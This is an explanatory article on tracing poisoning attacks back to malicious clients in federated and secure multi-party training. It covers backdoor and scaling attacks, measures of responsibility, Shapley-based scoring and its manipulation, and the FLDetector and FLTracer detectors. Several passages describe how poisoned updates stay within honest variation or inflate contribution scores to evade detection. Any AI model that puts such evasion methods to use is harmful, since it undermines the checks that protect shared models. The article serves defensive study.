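# Identifying malicious clients after the fact in federated and multi-party training

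## How several parties train one model, and what an investigator has to work with

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several participants keep to themselves. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) defines it as many clients working on the same learning problem, coordinated by a central server or service provider, and traces the term to McMahan and colleagues in 2016. The clients may be phones, as when Apple used the technique for its keyboard in iOS 13, or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Groups of organisations usually have between two and a hundred members, according to *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026), and each member takes part throughout training. A network of phones can include millions.

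Because only the client sees its own data, a client can corrupt the shared model, and the damage may not be discovered until after release. Poison forensics is the work of tracing such a failure back to its source. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) distinguishes between tracing it to a single training example (sample attribution) and tracing it to a whole party, meaning any participant that contributes data or updates (party attribution). When the data are private, party attribution has the advantage of identifying who contributed the bad data without exposing individual records.

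### How the parties train

Federated training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds the current global model, a long list of parameters w(t), and sends it to all the clients or to a selection of them. Each client trains this model further on its own data. It then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with and returns the difference, the client update g. The server combines the updates and moves the global model:

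w(t+1) = w(t) + a · Agg(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

The learning rate a sets the size of the step, and Agg is the aggregation rule. The standard rule, FedAvg, averages the updates, often giving more weight to clients with more data. Robust aggregation rules try to filter out suspicious updates first. Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 2.0, and three clients return updates of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. With a = 1 and a plain average, the parameter moves to 2.1.

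Real training repeats this step many times. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLForensics, which scores each client's influence on a misclassification. Its main experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients and 1,500 rounds. All clients take part in every round, so the finished model is the starting model plus 150,000 small contributions.

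In secure multi-party computation, each data owner instead splits every number in its dataset into shares that look random on their own, and gives one share to each of a few servers. The servers exchange messages to add and multiply the hidden numbers, which lets them train a model on data that none of them can read. The trained model is also split into shares. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) describes this setting and proposes a method for scoring data owners within it.

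A federated client does its own training and reports the result, so it can falsify the data, the training or both. In secure multi-party computation, a data owner only supplies data and the protocol does the training, so the owner can attack only by supplying bad data. A federated server can normally see which client sent which update, but under secure multi-party computation the investigation, like the training, has to work on secret shares.

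### How a party poisons the model

An untargeted poisoning attack degrades the model on all inputs. Most of the literature uses that name, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks. A targeted attack makes the model give a chosen wrong answer (the target label) on chosen inputs (the target inputs) without reducing its general performance. In a backdoor attack, a target input is any input that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. NIST lists backdoors separately from targeted poisoning, but Jia and colleagues count them as targeted attacks, which is more convenient here.

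Other targeted attacks need no trigger. In the "edge" attack on a fruit classifier, Jia and colleagues gave the malicious clients pictures of unripe bananas labeled "cucumber" and used other pictures of unripe bananas as the target inputs.

Untargeted attacks tend to show up in routine accuracy figures, but targeted attacks do not. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, test accuracy was 83.7% with no attack and 83.1% after a backdoor attack by 20 of the 100 clients, yet the model gave the target label to 68.2% of target inputs (the attack success rate). Forensic work concentrates on targeted attacks for this reason, and also because an investigation starts from an input that the attacker singled out, which an untargeted attack does not have. Jia and colleagues found their own method ineffective against untargeted attacks.

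Attacks also differ in what the malicious party falsifies. In data poisoning, it corrupts its training data, for instance by flipping labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it manipulates the update directly. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) rates model poisoning as the stronger attack, because the update doesn't have to resemble anything that ordinary local training would produce. The "scaling" attack is a simple case. If the third client in the example above trains on poisoned data, arrives at −0.1, and multiplies it by ten before sending it, the average becomes −0.2 and the parameter falls to 1.8, even though the other two clients pushed it upwards. Cruder versions are easy to spot, but a malicious update can also keep plausible values and a plausible direction.

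Poisoned data alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. The 68.2% above comes from a scaling attack with the multiplier set to one, meaning that the malicious clients trained normally on poisoned data. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and updates were combined by plain averaging. On two other image datasets, the same attack succeeded about 95% of the time. Data poisoning has been less effective in other studies. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work in which mislabelled data had little effect in federated training because averaging with honest updates diluted it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) likewise found that data poisoning had limited success against robust aggregation rules, though the attacks it tested were untargeted.

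### What the investigator starts from

A forensic investigation begins with the deployed model, one misclassified input and the wrong label it received, a list of the parties, and a training record. The record is whatever someone saved during training, and its contents limit what the investigator can find out.

Jia and colleagues save the global model and every client's update every tenth round, and call each saved round a checkpoint. For CIFAR-10 that makes 150 checkpoints and 15.22 gigabytes, which they consider acceptable for a data centre. Each saved model or update takes only about one megabyte because the network is tiny. The same schedule for a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, would take about 60 terabytes. At selected steps, Rose and colleagues save the learning rate, the model parameters and compressed gradients for the training examples. A gradient is the direction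 in which an example pushes the parameters. They store these records in secret-shared form during training because the data owners may later be unavailable or legally required to delete their data.

In either setting, someone has to decide what to save before anyone knows there is an attack or which rounds it will affect. If the server selects only some clients in each round, an investigator will have no updates to examine from a client that took part only between checkpoints.

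Often no usable record exists. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of a group's updates. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) points out that existing federated forensic methods, including FLForensics, need the individual updates in plain form. Cost is another obstacle, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) observes that large-scale training pipelines typically do not retain gradients. Any record that does exist is sensitive. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warns in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* against assuming that the information clients exchange is anonymous, so an intruder might want to steal an archive of updates.

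One party may be responsible, or several, since an attacker who controls more than one can spread the poison among them. It may also be that no party is responsible. Models make ordinary mistakes, for example on classes with too few training examples. An outsider may have altered the input after deployment to fool a clean model, which NIST classes as an evasion attack. The report that prompted the investigation may also be dishonest. Rose and colleagues note that a malicious user could submit an input to incriminate a data owner, but they assume that this does not happen, as do Gao and colleagues.

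Jia and colleagues tested whether their method could distinguish errors caused by an attack from ordinary mistakes. Given 50 misclassified target inputs and 50 other misclassified inputs, it correctly sorted 96% of the target inputs and 98% of the others. But a deployed model's errors are unlikely to be half attacks. If an attack caused 10 of 1,000 errors, the same rates would flag about 10 errors from the attack and 20 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of the investigations would be into errors that no attacker caused.

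### How different the parties' data are

Investigators compare parties with one another, so it matters how alike the honest ones are. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every party's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distribution differs from party to party. Data in real groups are nearly always non-IID. Some groups include a label-rich honest client, which is an honest client with unusually many examples of the target label. Its data cause its updates to push the model towards that label, so an investigator who can't see the data can mistake it for a malicious client.

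Experimenters usually start from one public dataset and divide it unevenly among the clients, using one of two parameters to set how unevenly. Jia and colleagues use a probability, rho. They divide the clients into as many groups as there are classes, send each example to the group for its own class with probability rho, and split the remaining probability equally among the other groups. *FLTrust* (2020) gives the example of handwritten digits with rho = 0.5, where an image of a five goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each of the nine other groups with probability of about 0.056. If the classes are equally large, about half the images held by a client in group 5 are fives, compared with one in eighteen for a client in any other group. With ten classes, rho = 0.1 makes the data IID.

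Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Its parameter alpha controls how much these mixes differ from the overall mix. As alpha approaches infinity, all clients' mixes become identical, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each and found that skew reduces accuracy even without an attack. In their most uneven settings, accuracy under plain FedAvg was 30.1%.

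A high rho means the parties are very different, whereas a high alpha means they are similar. Jia and colleagues use rho = 0.5 by default. Rose and colleagues use alpha = 100 with ten data owners, and at that setting each class makes up 10% of an owner's data, give or take about three percentage points. The accuracy figures for UTrace therefore describe owners that are almost interchangeable, and they aren't directly comparable with the FLForensics figures. Both parameters change only the proportions of the classes, so two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but different scanners would count as identical under either.

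### Accusing a party and ranking the parties

Four counts describe how well a method's list of accused parties matches the truly malicious ones. The table reconstructs these counts for one result from the CIFAR-10 experiments, which had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The method was Poison Forensics, designed for training on pooled data. Jia and colleagues adapted it to clients for comparison.

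| | Accused | Not accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Honest clients | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of malicious parties that the method accuses, here 20 out of 20, or 100%. Some authors instead report the false negative rate, the share of malicious parties that the method misses. The false positive rate is the share of honest parties that it accuses, here 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Detection accuracy is the share of all parties that it classifies correctly, here 90 out of 100, or 90%.

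An accuracy of 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that accused nobody would score 80% on the same clients. Poison Forensics accused 30 clients, 10 of whom were honest, so an accused client had a one in three chance of being innocent. That figure matters most to the accused client, but it can't be read directly from any of the three standard measures.

Other methods rank the parties by suspicion and are evaluated with different measures. Mean reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the highest-ranked malicious party, averaged over many trials. A value of 1 means that a malicious party ranked first every time. Mean average precision also reflects the positions of the other malicious parties. For each malicious party, it uses the share of parties ranked at or above that position that are malicious, then averages these shares within each trial and across trials.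 If two of ten parties are malicious and they rank first and fourth, the reciprocal rank is 1 and the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

Turning a ranking into an accusation requires choosing a score above which a party counts as malicious. Rose and colleagues trained clean models, scored the owners on those models' ordinary mistakes, and set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of such scores would exceed it. They then tested Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images but leaves their labels correct. With the poison spread over four of the ten owners, UTrace ranked a malicious owner first in every trial (a mean reciprocal rank of 1.0) but never scored one above the threshold (a true positive rate of zero). Against BadNets, a simple backdoor attack that uses a visible patch, again with four malicious owners, the mean reciprocal rank was also 1.0, but the true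 positive rate was 95%.

A ranking only has to place guilty parties above innocent ones in the same case, even by a narrow margin. A threshold has to separate guilty parties' scores from all the scores that honest parties get when a clean model makes a mistake. Some party comes first in every ranking, even when nobody is guilty, so a ranking alone cannot show that every party is innocent. If other evidence has shown that one of the parties poisoned the model, a ranking is a sensible guide to whom to examine first. Expelling a party because of its score requires a threshold that honest parties rarely cross.

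## Three meanings of "responsible for the failure"

An investigator has to decide what the score should measure before setting a threshold for accusations. Researchers use "responsible" in at least three senses, often without distinguishing them.

A party is responsible under what might be called the unusualness test if its contribution stands out from the others, for example because its client update is much larger or points in a different direction. This test only compares the parties with each other, so it can be applied even when no failure has occurred.

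Under the influence test, a party is responsible if its contribution pushed the model towards this particular misclassification. Jia and colleagues measure this using the loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in a given label. A client gets a high influence score if its updates tended to lower the loss for the target input paired with the target label.

Under the necessity test, a party is responsible if the failure would not have happened without it. The direct way to check is a leave-one-party-out test, which retrains without the party to see whether the failure disappears. Lawyers call the same idea "but-for causation". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *causation in the law* describes it as the most widely used test of causal contribution, but reports criticism that it is too broad, too narrow, or both.

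### Four parties against the three tests

Suppose ten hospitals train a model to sort photographs of skin lesions into "harmless" and "suspicious". Six of them hold ordinary data. The other four are as follows:

- The clinic specialises in rare tropical infections. Its photographs look like nobody else's, but their labels are correct.
- Hospital B has copied some of its photographs of suspicious lesions, added a blue dot to each copy and labeled the copies "harmless". It then trains exactly as instructed.
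- Hospitals C and D have done the same with a green dot, and both hold the same poisoned photographs.

The poisoned copies are a small part of each dataset, so the updates from B, C and D look ordinary. Each hospital's poisoned copies are enough to plant its backdoor without help. The finished model classifies any lesion as harmless if the photograph has a blue or green dot.

| | Is its contribution unusual? | Did it push the model towards an error? | Does an error disappear without it? |
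|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital B | No | Yes, blue dot | Yes, blue dot |
| Hospital C | No | Yes, green dot | No |
| Hospital D | No | Yes, green dot | No |

The unusualness test flags the innocent clinic and clears all three poisoners. Real detectors have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues point out that FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent between rounds, cannot catch clients that poison their data but follow the training procedure.

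The necessity test correctly identifies B but clears both C and D. If the investigator retrains without C, the model still learns from D's photographs to associate a green dot with "harmless", and vice versa. Rose and colleagues prove a version of this result for an idealised model that can fit the clean and the poisoned data at once. An investigator who removed one hospital at a time would conclude that no hospital was responsible for the green-dot error, although removing C and D together would fix it.

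The influence test flags all three poisoners here, because it measures what each hospital contributed, whether or not another hospital contributed the same thing. But it might also flag the clinic if most of the clinic's photographs showed harmless lesions. The clinic would then be a label-rich honest client, and its updates could push the model towards "harmless" on photographs with dots as well.

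Small changes to the example also change the results of the necessity test. If C and D each held only half the poison needed to plant the backdoor, removing either one would correct the error, so both would count as responsible. The test can also implicate an innocent party. If the model scored the wrong label only slightly above the right one, leaving out an honest hospital's data might correct the error.

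### Dividing responsibility between parties

One way to deal with duplicated poison is to assign each client a degree of responsibility instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of an election, where each of the winner's supporters is less responsible for an 11–0 win than for a 6–5 win. It defines the degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's own contribution decisive. In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6.

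Hospital C becomes decisive after one change, the removal of D, so C and D each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the green-dot error. B has a degree of 1 for the blue-dot error, and the clinic has a degree of 0 for both errors.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which something passes if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. C passes because the group without D is sufficient to produce the green-dot error, and C is necessary within that group.

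Both approaches give a sensible answer for C and D, but they require the investigator to know what happens when several parties are removed together. With ten hospitals, there are 10 ways to remove one and 45 ways to remove two. An attacker who spreads the poison across more hospitals forces the investigator to try larger groups.

### Responsibility for an error and contribution to accuracy

A separate body of research scores clients for their general contribution to a model, usually to divide rewards among them. Its standard measure is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the parties join the training one at a time. Each party is credited with the improvement that occurs when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

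φ(k) = (1/n!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of parties that joined before k, and v is the usefulness of the model trained by a given set, generally its accuracy on a test set.

In an example with three hospitals, X, Y and Z, v is the number of percentage points by which training improves accuracy. It is 48 for X alone, 48 for Y alone and 60 for Z alone. It is 60 for X and Y together, 72 for either of them with Z, and 75 for all three.

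| Order of joining | Credit to X | Credit to Y | Credit to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 48 | 12 | 15 |
| X, Z, Y | 48 | 3 | 24 |
| Y, X, Z | 12 | 48 | 15 |
| Y, Z, X | 3 | 48 | 24 |
| Z, X, Y | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| Z, Y, X | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21 | 21 | 33 |

The three values add up to the full 75 points, and X and Y, which are interchangeable, get the same value. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) lists these as two of four fairness properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The other two are that a party that never adds anything gets zero, and that values calculated for two measures of usefulness can be added.

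Leave-one-out scores, the accuracy with everyone minus the accuracy without a given party, are much lower, at 3 for X, 3 for Y and 15 for Z. X and Y hold data that partly overlap with the others', so removing either one barely lowers accuracy. The necessity test fails to detect duplicated poison for the same reason, because removing one copy leaves the others in place.

Now suppose Z planted a backdoor. Z can still have the highest Shapley value, because an ordinary test set contains no photographs with the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't lower Z's score. Z's useful data can be genuine. In the scaling attack that Jia and colleagues tested, malicious clients kept their original training examples and added poisoned copies, so they still trained the model on the real task.

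Even a cruder attacker can get an unremarkable score. Pejo and colleagues trained a model with five clients, one of which flipped its labels. Under plain averaging, an approximation of the Shapley value gave the attacker 0.192 and the honest clients between 0.191 and 0.222. Under Zeno, a robust aggregation rule, the attacker's score rose to 0.210, the highest of the five. These differences were well within the variation between runs, so the scores were no basis for identifying the attacker. A simpler measure ranked the attacker last in both cases, based on whether each client's update pointed in the same direction as the combined update. That measure is closer to a test of unusualness and would also penalise an honest client with unusual data.

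By contrast, *FedSV* (2025) reports that Shapley values can identify malicious clients early in training. This is plausible for attacks that damage whatever the score measures. If the score measures accuracy, it helps little against a backdoor that leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

The ranking of clients depends heavily on the measure. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored the same clients for their effect on accuracy, fairness, tolerance of random noise and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to fool a model. With 20 clients, the accuracy ranking had almost no correlation with the other three. With four clients, the correlations were less consistent and reached −0.39 in one setting, where clients that improved accuracy tended to weaken resistance to adversarial examples. Pejo did not test backdoors,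 but the results are a reason not to treat a high accuracy score as proof of good behaviour.

The formula works with any measure, including the failure under investigation. Let v be 1 if a model makes the green-dot error and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever of C and D joins first then gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, matching its degree of responsibility. If C and D instead each hold half the necessary poison, both are decisive and have a degree of responsibility of 1, but their Shapley values are still 1/2 because Shapley values have to add up to the total. Either way, an exact calculation needs a model for every possible group of parties, or 1,024 groups for ten hospitals, including the empty one.

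### How parties can manipulate their scores

Contribution scores usually assume that clients behave honestly while the server measures them. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest client can raise its score. In the main experiments, the lowest-scoring of ten clients predicted the next global model from previous ones, then sent an update that matched the prediction instead of an update trained on its own poor data. In one test this moved the client from last place to second. The attack raised scores under five scoring methods, including one based on Shapley values and one based on leaving clients out. Final accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points compared with honest training, and it often rose.

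Pejo and colleagues designed one attack to raise the attacker's score and another to lower a chosen rival's. Their attacker needed access to the other clients' updates and at least part of the server's test data, which is a lot to assume. The attack on a rival also reduced the attacker's own score even more than the rival's, and repeating it damaged the model.

Retraining can also let a dishonest client inflate its measured contribution. In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), three clients trained together and then took part in retraining on different portions of their data. A dishonest client supplied bad data whenever a worse model would make its contribution look more valuable. This raised its Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out score several hundredfold, though the latter started from a very small base. The paper proposes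 a variant of the Shapley value, Truth-Shapley, that removes the incentive to cheat only if each client believes that its real data produce the most useful model.

A poisoner under investigation has an incentive to shift the blame. When the investigator retrains the model without an innocent hospital, the poisoner can leave out its poison. The error then disappears, and the innocent hospital appears to have caused it.

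Secure aggregation makes matters worse because it hides individual updates from the server. Only the client itself can then calculate what the combined model would be without its update, so it has to report its own leave-one-out score, as *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) explains. Checking reported scores can catch cheats but may also hurt honest clients. In *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), a scheme for federated learning without a central server, the checks detected every member of colluding groups of three, five and seven among 25 clients, but also flagged some honest ones.

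### Intent

None of the three tests can establish that a party meant to cause the failure, because the model would be the same either way. Hospital B might have planted the blue-dot photographs itself, or an intruder might have added them to its files. C and D might have conspired, or unknowingly bought the same contaminated dataset. Jia and colleagues count a genuine client as malicious if an attacker has taken it over, and Rose and colleagues write of "compromised" data owners.

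Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the party knew. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the party should have expected, given its beliefs. Suppose a hospital bought photographs from a contractor and thought there was a 1% chance that training on them would create a backdoor for which it would be fully responsible. Its degree of blame is 0.01, even if the backdoor does appear and its degree of responsibility is 1. Evidence about what the hospital knew has to come from other sources, such as purchase records, access logs or interviews. The distinction matters because, as Rose and colleagues warn, a false accusation can expose an innocent data owner to legal action.

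### What each test requires

The unusualness test needs the parties' individual updates but no known failure, so a server can apply it during training. The influence test needs a known failure and a training record. The necessity test also needs a known failure, but it doesn't need the record if the investigator can retrain the model. Retraining requires the remaining parties' data or honest cooperation, and enough computing power to repeat the training for each suspected party.

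## Judging a client by how unusual its updates are

Investigators can run this test with only the clients' stored updates, without a misclassified input. They usually estimate what each client's update should have looked like, using either the other clients' updates from the same round or the client's own earlier updates, and suspect the clients whose actual updates differ most from the estimate.

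This reasoning assumes that poisoning changes a malicious client's updates, that the change is larger than the ordinary differences among honest clients, and that most clients are honest, so the common pattern is the honest one. If all three assumptions hold, the few clients with unusual updates are the malicious ones.

### FLDetector

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with its own past. An honest client repeats the same calculation on the same data in every round, so its next update should follow from its last one and from how far the global model has moved since. A client that fabricates its updates has no such constraint. The server checks for this as follows:

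1. It predicts each client's update as the client's previous update plus H · (w(t) − w(t−1)), where H is the rate at which updates change as the model moves. An exact H would need a row and a column for every parameter, so the server approximates it from recent global models and combined updates, and uses the same H for every client.
2. It measures the distance between the predicted and the actual update, as a share of all the clients' distances in that round.
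3. It averages this share over several recent rounds to get the client's suspicion score.
4. It checks whether the scores form more than one group. The check, called the gap statistic, compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly random numbers would. If there is only one group, the server accuses nobody.
5. Otherwise it splits the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and accuses the group with the higher average score. It then removes those clients and restarts training.

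The earlier example with three clients and one parameter shows why this can catch a scaling attack. Suppose each client's training moves the parameter to the value that best suits its own data: 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9. From a starting value of 2.0, their updates are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. Whenever the global parameter rises by 0.1, each of these updates falls by 0.1, so H is −1. If the third client multiplies its update by ten, it sends −1.0 and the parameter falls to 1.8. The server now predicts updates of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.8. The first two clients send exactly those values. The third computes +0.1, multiplies it by ten and sends +1.0, which is 1.8 away from its predicted update.

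In practice the attacker also distorts H, because the server estimates it from combined updates that include the attacker's. Here the estimate would be −4, the average of −1, −1 and −10, and the mismatches would be 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. The attacker still has the largest mismatch, but the honest clients now look somewhat suspicious too. The mathematical guarantee in *FLDetector* covers only IID data and attackers who reverse the sign of their updates.

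Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector against three attacks: the scaling and edge attacks, which appeared earlier, and "a little is enough", in which malicious clients plant a backdoor with updates calculated to stay within the normal range. A fifth of the clients were malicious in every test (20 out of 100, or 8 out of 40 for the fruit photographs). The table gives the detection accuracy that Jia and colleagues report.

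| Dataset | Scaling | A little is enough | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-Fruits (fruit photographs) | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

A method that flagged no clients would score 0.80 in every cell, and FLDetector beat that in only two of the fifteen. It scored 0.40 on CIFAR-10 because it flagged 46 clients, 43 of whom were honest. A client it flagged there was less likely to be malicious than one picked at random.

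The zeros are stranger, because they mean that FLDetector flagged all 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. Jia and colleagues blame non-IID data, which make honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart, but that should produce results closer to guesswork. To misclassify every client, a detector has to separate the two groups perfectly and then flag the wrong one. One possible explanation is that honest updates fluctuate from round to round, because each client trains on small random batches, while updates that colluding clients calculate from an average fluctuate less, which would make the attackers more predictable.

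*FLDetector* reports very different results for the same attack, with an accuracy of 1.00 on MNIST and 0.80 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 when 28% of clients are malicious. Neil Gong is an author of both papers, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The FLDetector paper does report a similar reversal in one test, where a simplified variant that scored clients only by the size of their updates also had an accuracy of 0.00. Until someone explains the discrepancy, an investigator can't know in advance whether FLDetector's list of suspects is right or exactly backwards.

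### FLTracer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FLTracer*, compare each client both with the other clients and with its own past. They argue that looking at an update as one long list of numbers hides small manipulations, so they extract four features from it:

- the signs of the values, which change if an attacker reverses the update;
- the rank of each value among all the clients' values for the same parameter, which gives every parameter equal weight however small its values are;
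- the values in the final layer, where the network chooses a label and where mislabelled data have most of their effect;
- the values in the earlier layers, which turn an image into features and where most backdoors lodge.

For each of the first three features, the server reduces every client to one number and measures its distance from the median. It divides this distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, and flags the client if the result exceeds 2.5. If five clients have the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and the median distance is 1. The last client scores 7/1.4826, or about 4.7, so the server flags it. The others all score below 1.4.

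Detecting backdoors takes a more elaborate check. Image networks consist largely of small filters, and the server scores each of a client's filters by how much it differs from the other clients' versions. Then, for each layer, it correlates the client's scores with the median scores across clients. If a client is training a backdoor, this correlation tends to weaken in the deeper layers. The same can happen with an honest client whose data is very unusual, so the server usually treats such a client only as a suspect.

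To decide between candidates, the server uses each client's history to predict how far its current pattern should be from its earlier one. It makes this prediction with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. The prediction allows for a hospital with unusual patients, because that hospital is unusual in every round, but not for the abrupt change when a client switches from clean to poisoned data.

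FLTracer's results are much better than FLDetector's. Across 57 combinations of attack, dataset and network with non-IID data, it had an average true positive rate of 96.88% and a false positive rate of 2.67%. Against backdoors alone, the rates were 99.1% and 2.3%, compared with 85.9% and 18.3% for the best of the three rival detectors. When Zhang and colleagues gave each client only one class of image, the most extreme skew they tried, the rates were 94% and 7.67%. They also tested FLTracer on movement data from 30 smartphone users, where the differences between clients were real rather than simulated. It caught at least 98.5% of the backdoor attackers, with a false positive rate below 5%. FLTracer can also suggest the kind of attack, based on which feature was abnormal, and was right for 80% of backdoor attacks.

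Comparing a client with its past only works if the client wasn't already attacking then. In these experiments, the backdoor attacks began after the model had converged, at round 200 on CIFAR-10, so the server had a long record of normal behaviour. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the attackers poisoned every round from the start. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who starts in the first round, and the backdoor then worked on only 14% of target inputs. But for that test they accused every candidate without checking its history, and that check is what protects honest clients with unusual data.

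An honest client can also change abruptly, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. Zhang and colleagues accept that FLTracer will exclude such clients, but it does cope with gradual change. In one test on driving photographs, the clients started with daytime images and later added dusk and night images. FLTracer blocked the backdoor even though the attack began in the same round that the dusk images were introduced.

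Removing FLTracer's history check raised its false positive rate from 6.8% to 14.7% against one stealthy backdoor attack. Against an attack that used a plain visible patch, the rate fell from 2.3% to 0.8%, and FLTracer still detected every attacker.

### Clients that poison their data but follow the procedure

A client can influence the global model only through its updates, so a backdoor that came from a client must have left some trace in them. But each detector relies on a particular kind of trace. FLDetector relies on the update being inconsistent with the client's earlier updates, which poisoned data alone might not cause. If the third client in the example doesn't scale its update, the parameter moves to 2.1, the server predicts −0.2 for that client and the client sends −0.2, so the mismatch is zero even if all of the client's data is poisoned.

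FLDetector's success against the scaling attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is surprising, because the multiplier there was one and the attackers only poisoned their data. It may have detected them because they added poisoned copies to their original examples, which could double the size of their datasets. Each client makes one pass over its data per round, so the attackers would take up to twice as many training steps and send larger updates, with larger mismatches. An attacker who replaced some clean examples with poisoned ones would not be exposed in this way.

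FLTracer's results are also inconclusive. Its simplest backdoor attack is nominally data poisoning, but the malicious clients also changed their training settings. On CIFAR-10, they halved the normal learning rate and made four passes over their data in each round, while honest clients made two. These settings, rather than the poisoned data, may account for some of what FLTracer detected.

### Attacks that stay within honest variation

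The premise that poisoning changes an update by more than honest clients' updates differ from each other is the weakest of the three, because the attacker can choose the size of the change. If two colluding clients each send −0.1 alongside the earlier honest updates of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the average falls from +0.1 to +0.02, even though an honest client sent the same value as the attackers. "A little is enough" applies this idea to every parameter at once.

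The more honest clients' updates differ from one another, the easier it is for an attacker to hide a malicious one among them. A stricter detector flags more clients, including more honest ones. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients as malicious, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. A large untargeted attack can widen the overall spread of updates so much that a subtle backdoor looks normal.

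Staying within the normal range does limit the attacker. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks to evade parts of FLTracer, assuming the attacker knew every honest client's update. The most successful one left the poison out of any layer where it would look suspicious. After 100 rounds, the backdoor worked on 27% of target inputs, whereas an undetected attack typically reached 90% within 36 rounds. Even a 27% success rate could be a serious problem in a medical or security system.

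### When malicious clients are the majority

FLTracer measures distance from the median, so it depends on an honest majority. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most half of the clients, and they tested up to 40%. But honest clients must be the majority in each round, not just overall. If a server picks ten clients at random from 100, of whom 40 are malicious, the malicious ones will outnumber the honest ones in about 15% of rounds, which would make the honest clients the outliers.

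FLDetector does not use the assumption. It flags whichever group of clients has the higher scores, however large that group is. In principle, this lets it handle a malicious majority, but it also made the reversed verdicts possible. A rule against flagging more than half of the clients would have prevented the server from expelling all 80 honest clients, though it would not have identified the 20 attackers.

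### Robust aggregation as a filter

Robust aggregation rules use the same idea to limit the influence of unusual updates, without necessarily identifying the clients that sent them. Median takes the middle value for each parameter instead of the average. Trim discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. FLTrust gives less weight to updates that disagree with one the server computes from a small clean dataset of its own. FLAME groups the updates by direction and leaves out the outliers.

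Jia and colleagues measured how often the backdoor from a scaling attack still worked under each rule:

| Dataset | Plain average | Trim | Median | FLTrust | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.3% | 89.2% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

The filters almost eliminated the backdoor on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Trim and Median made the backdoor considerably more effective, even though Trim was given the exact number of malicious clients. This is probably because malicious clients with the same goal send similar values, while honest clients with different data send more varied ones, and the filters remove the more extreme of these. When there was no attack, the filters lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% under plain averaging to between 75.5% and 81.1%.

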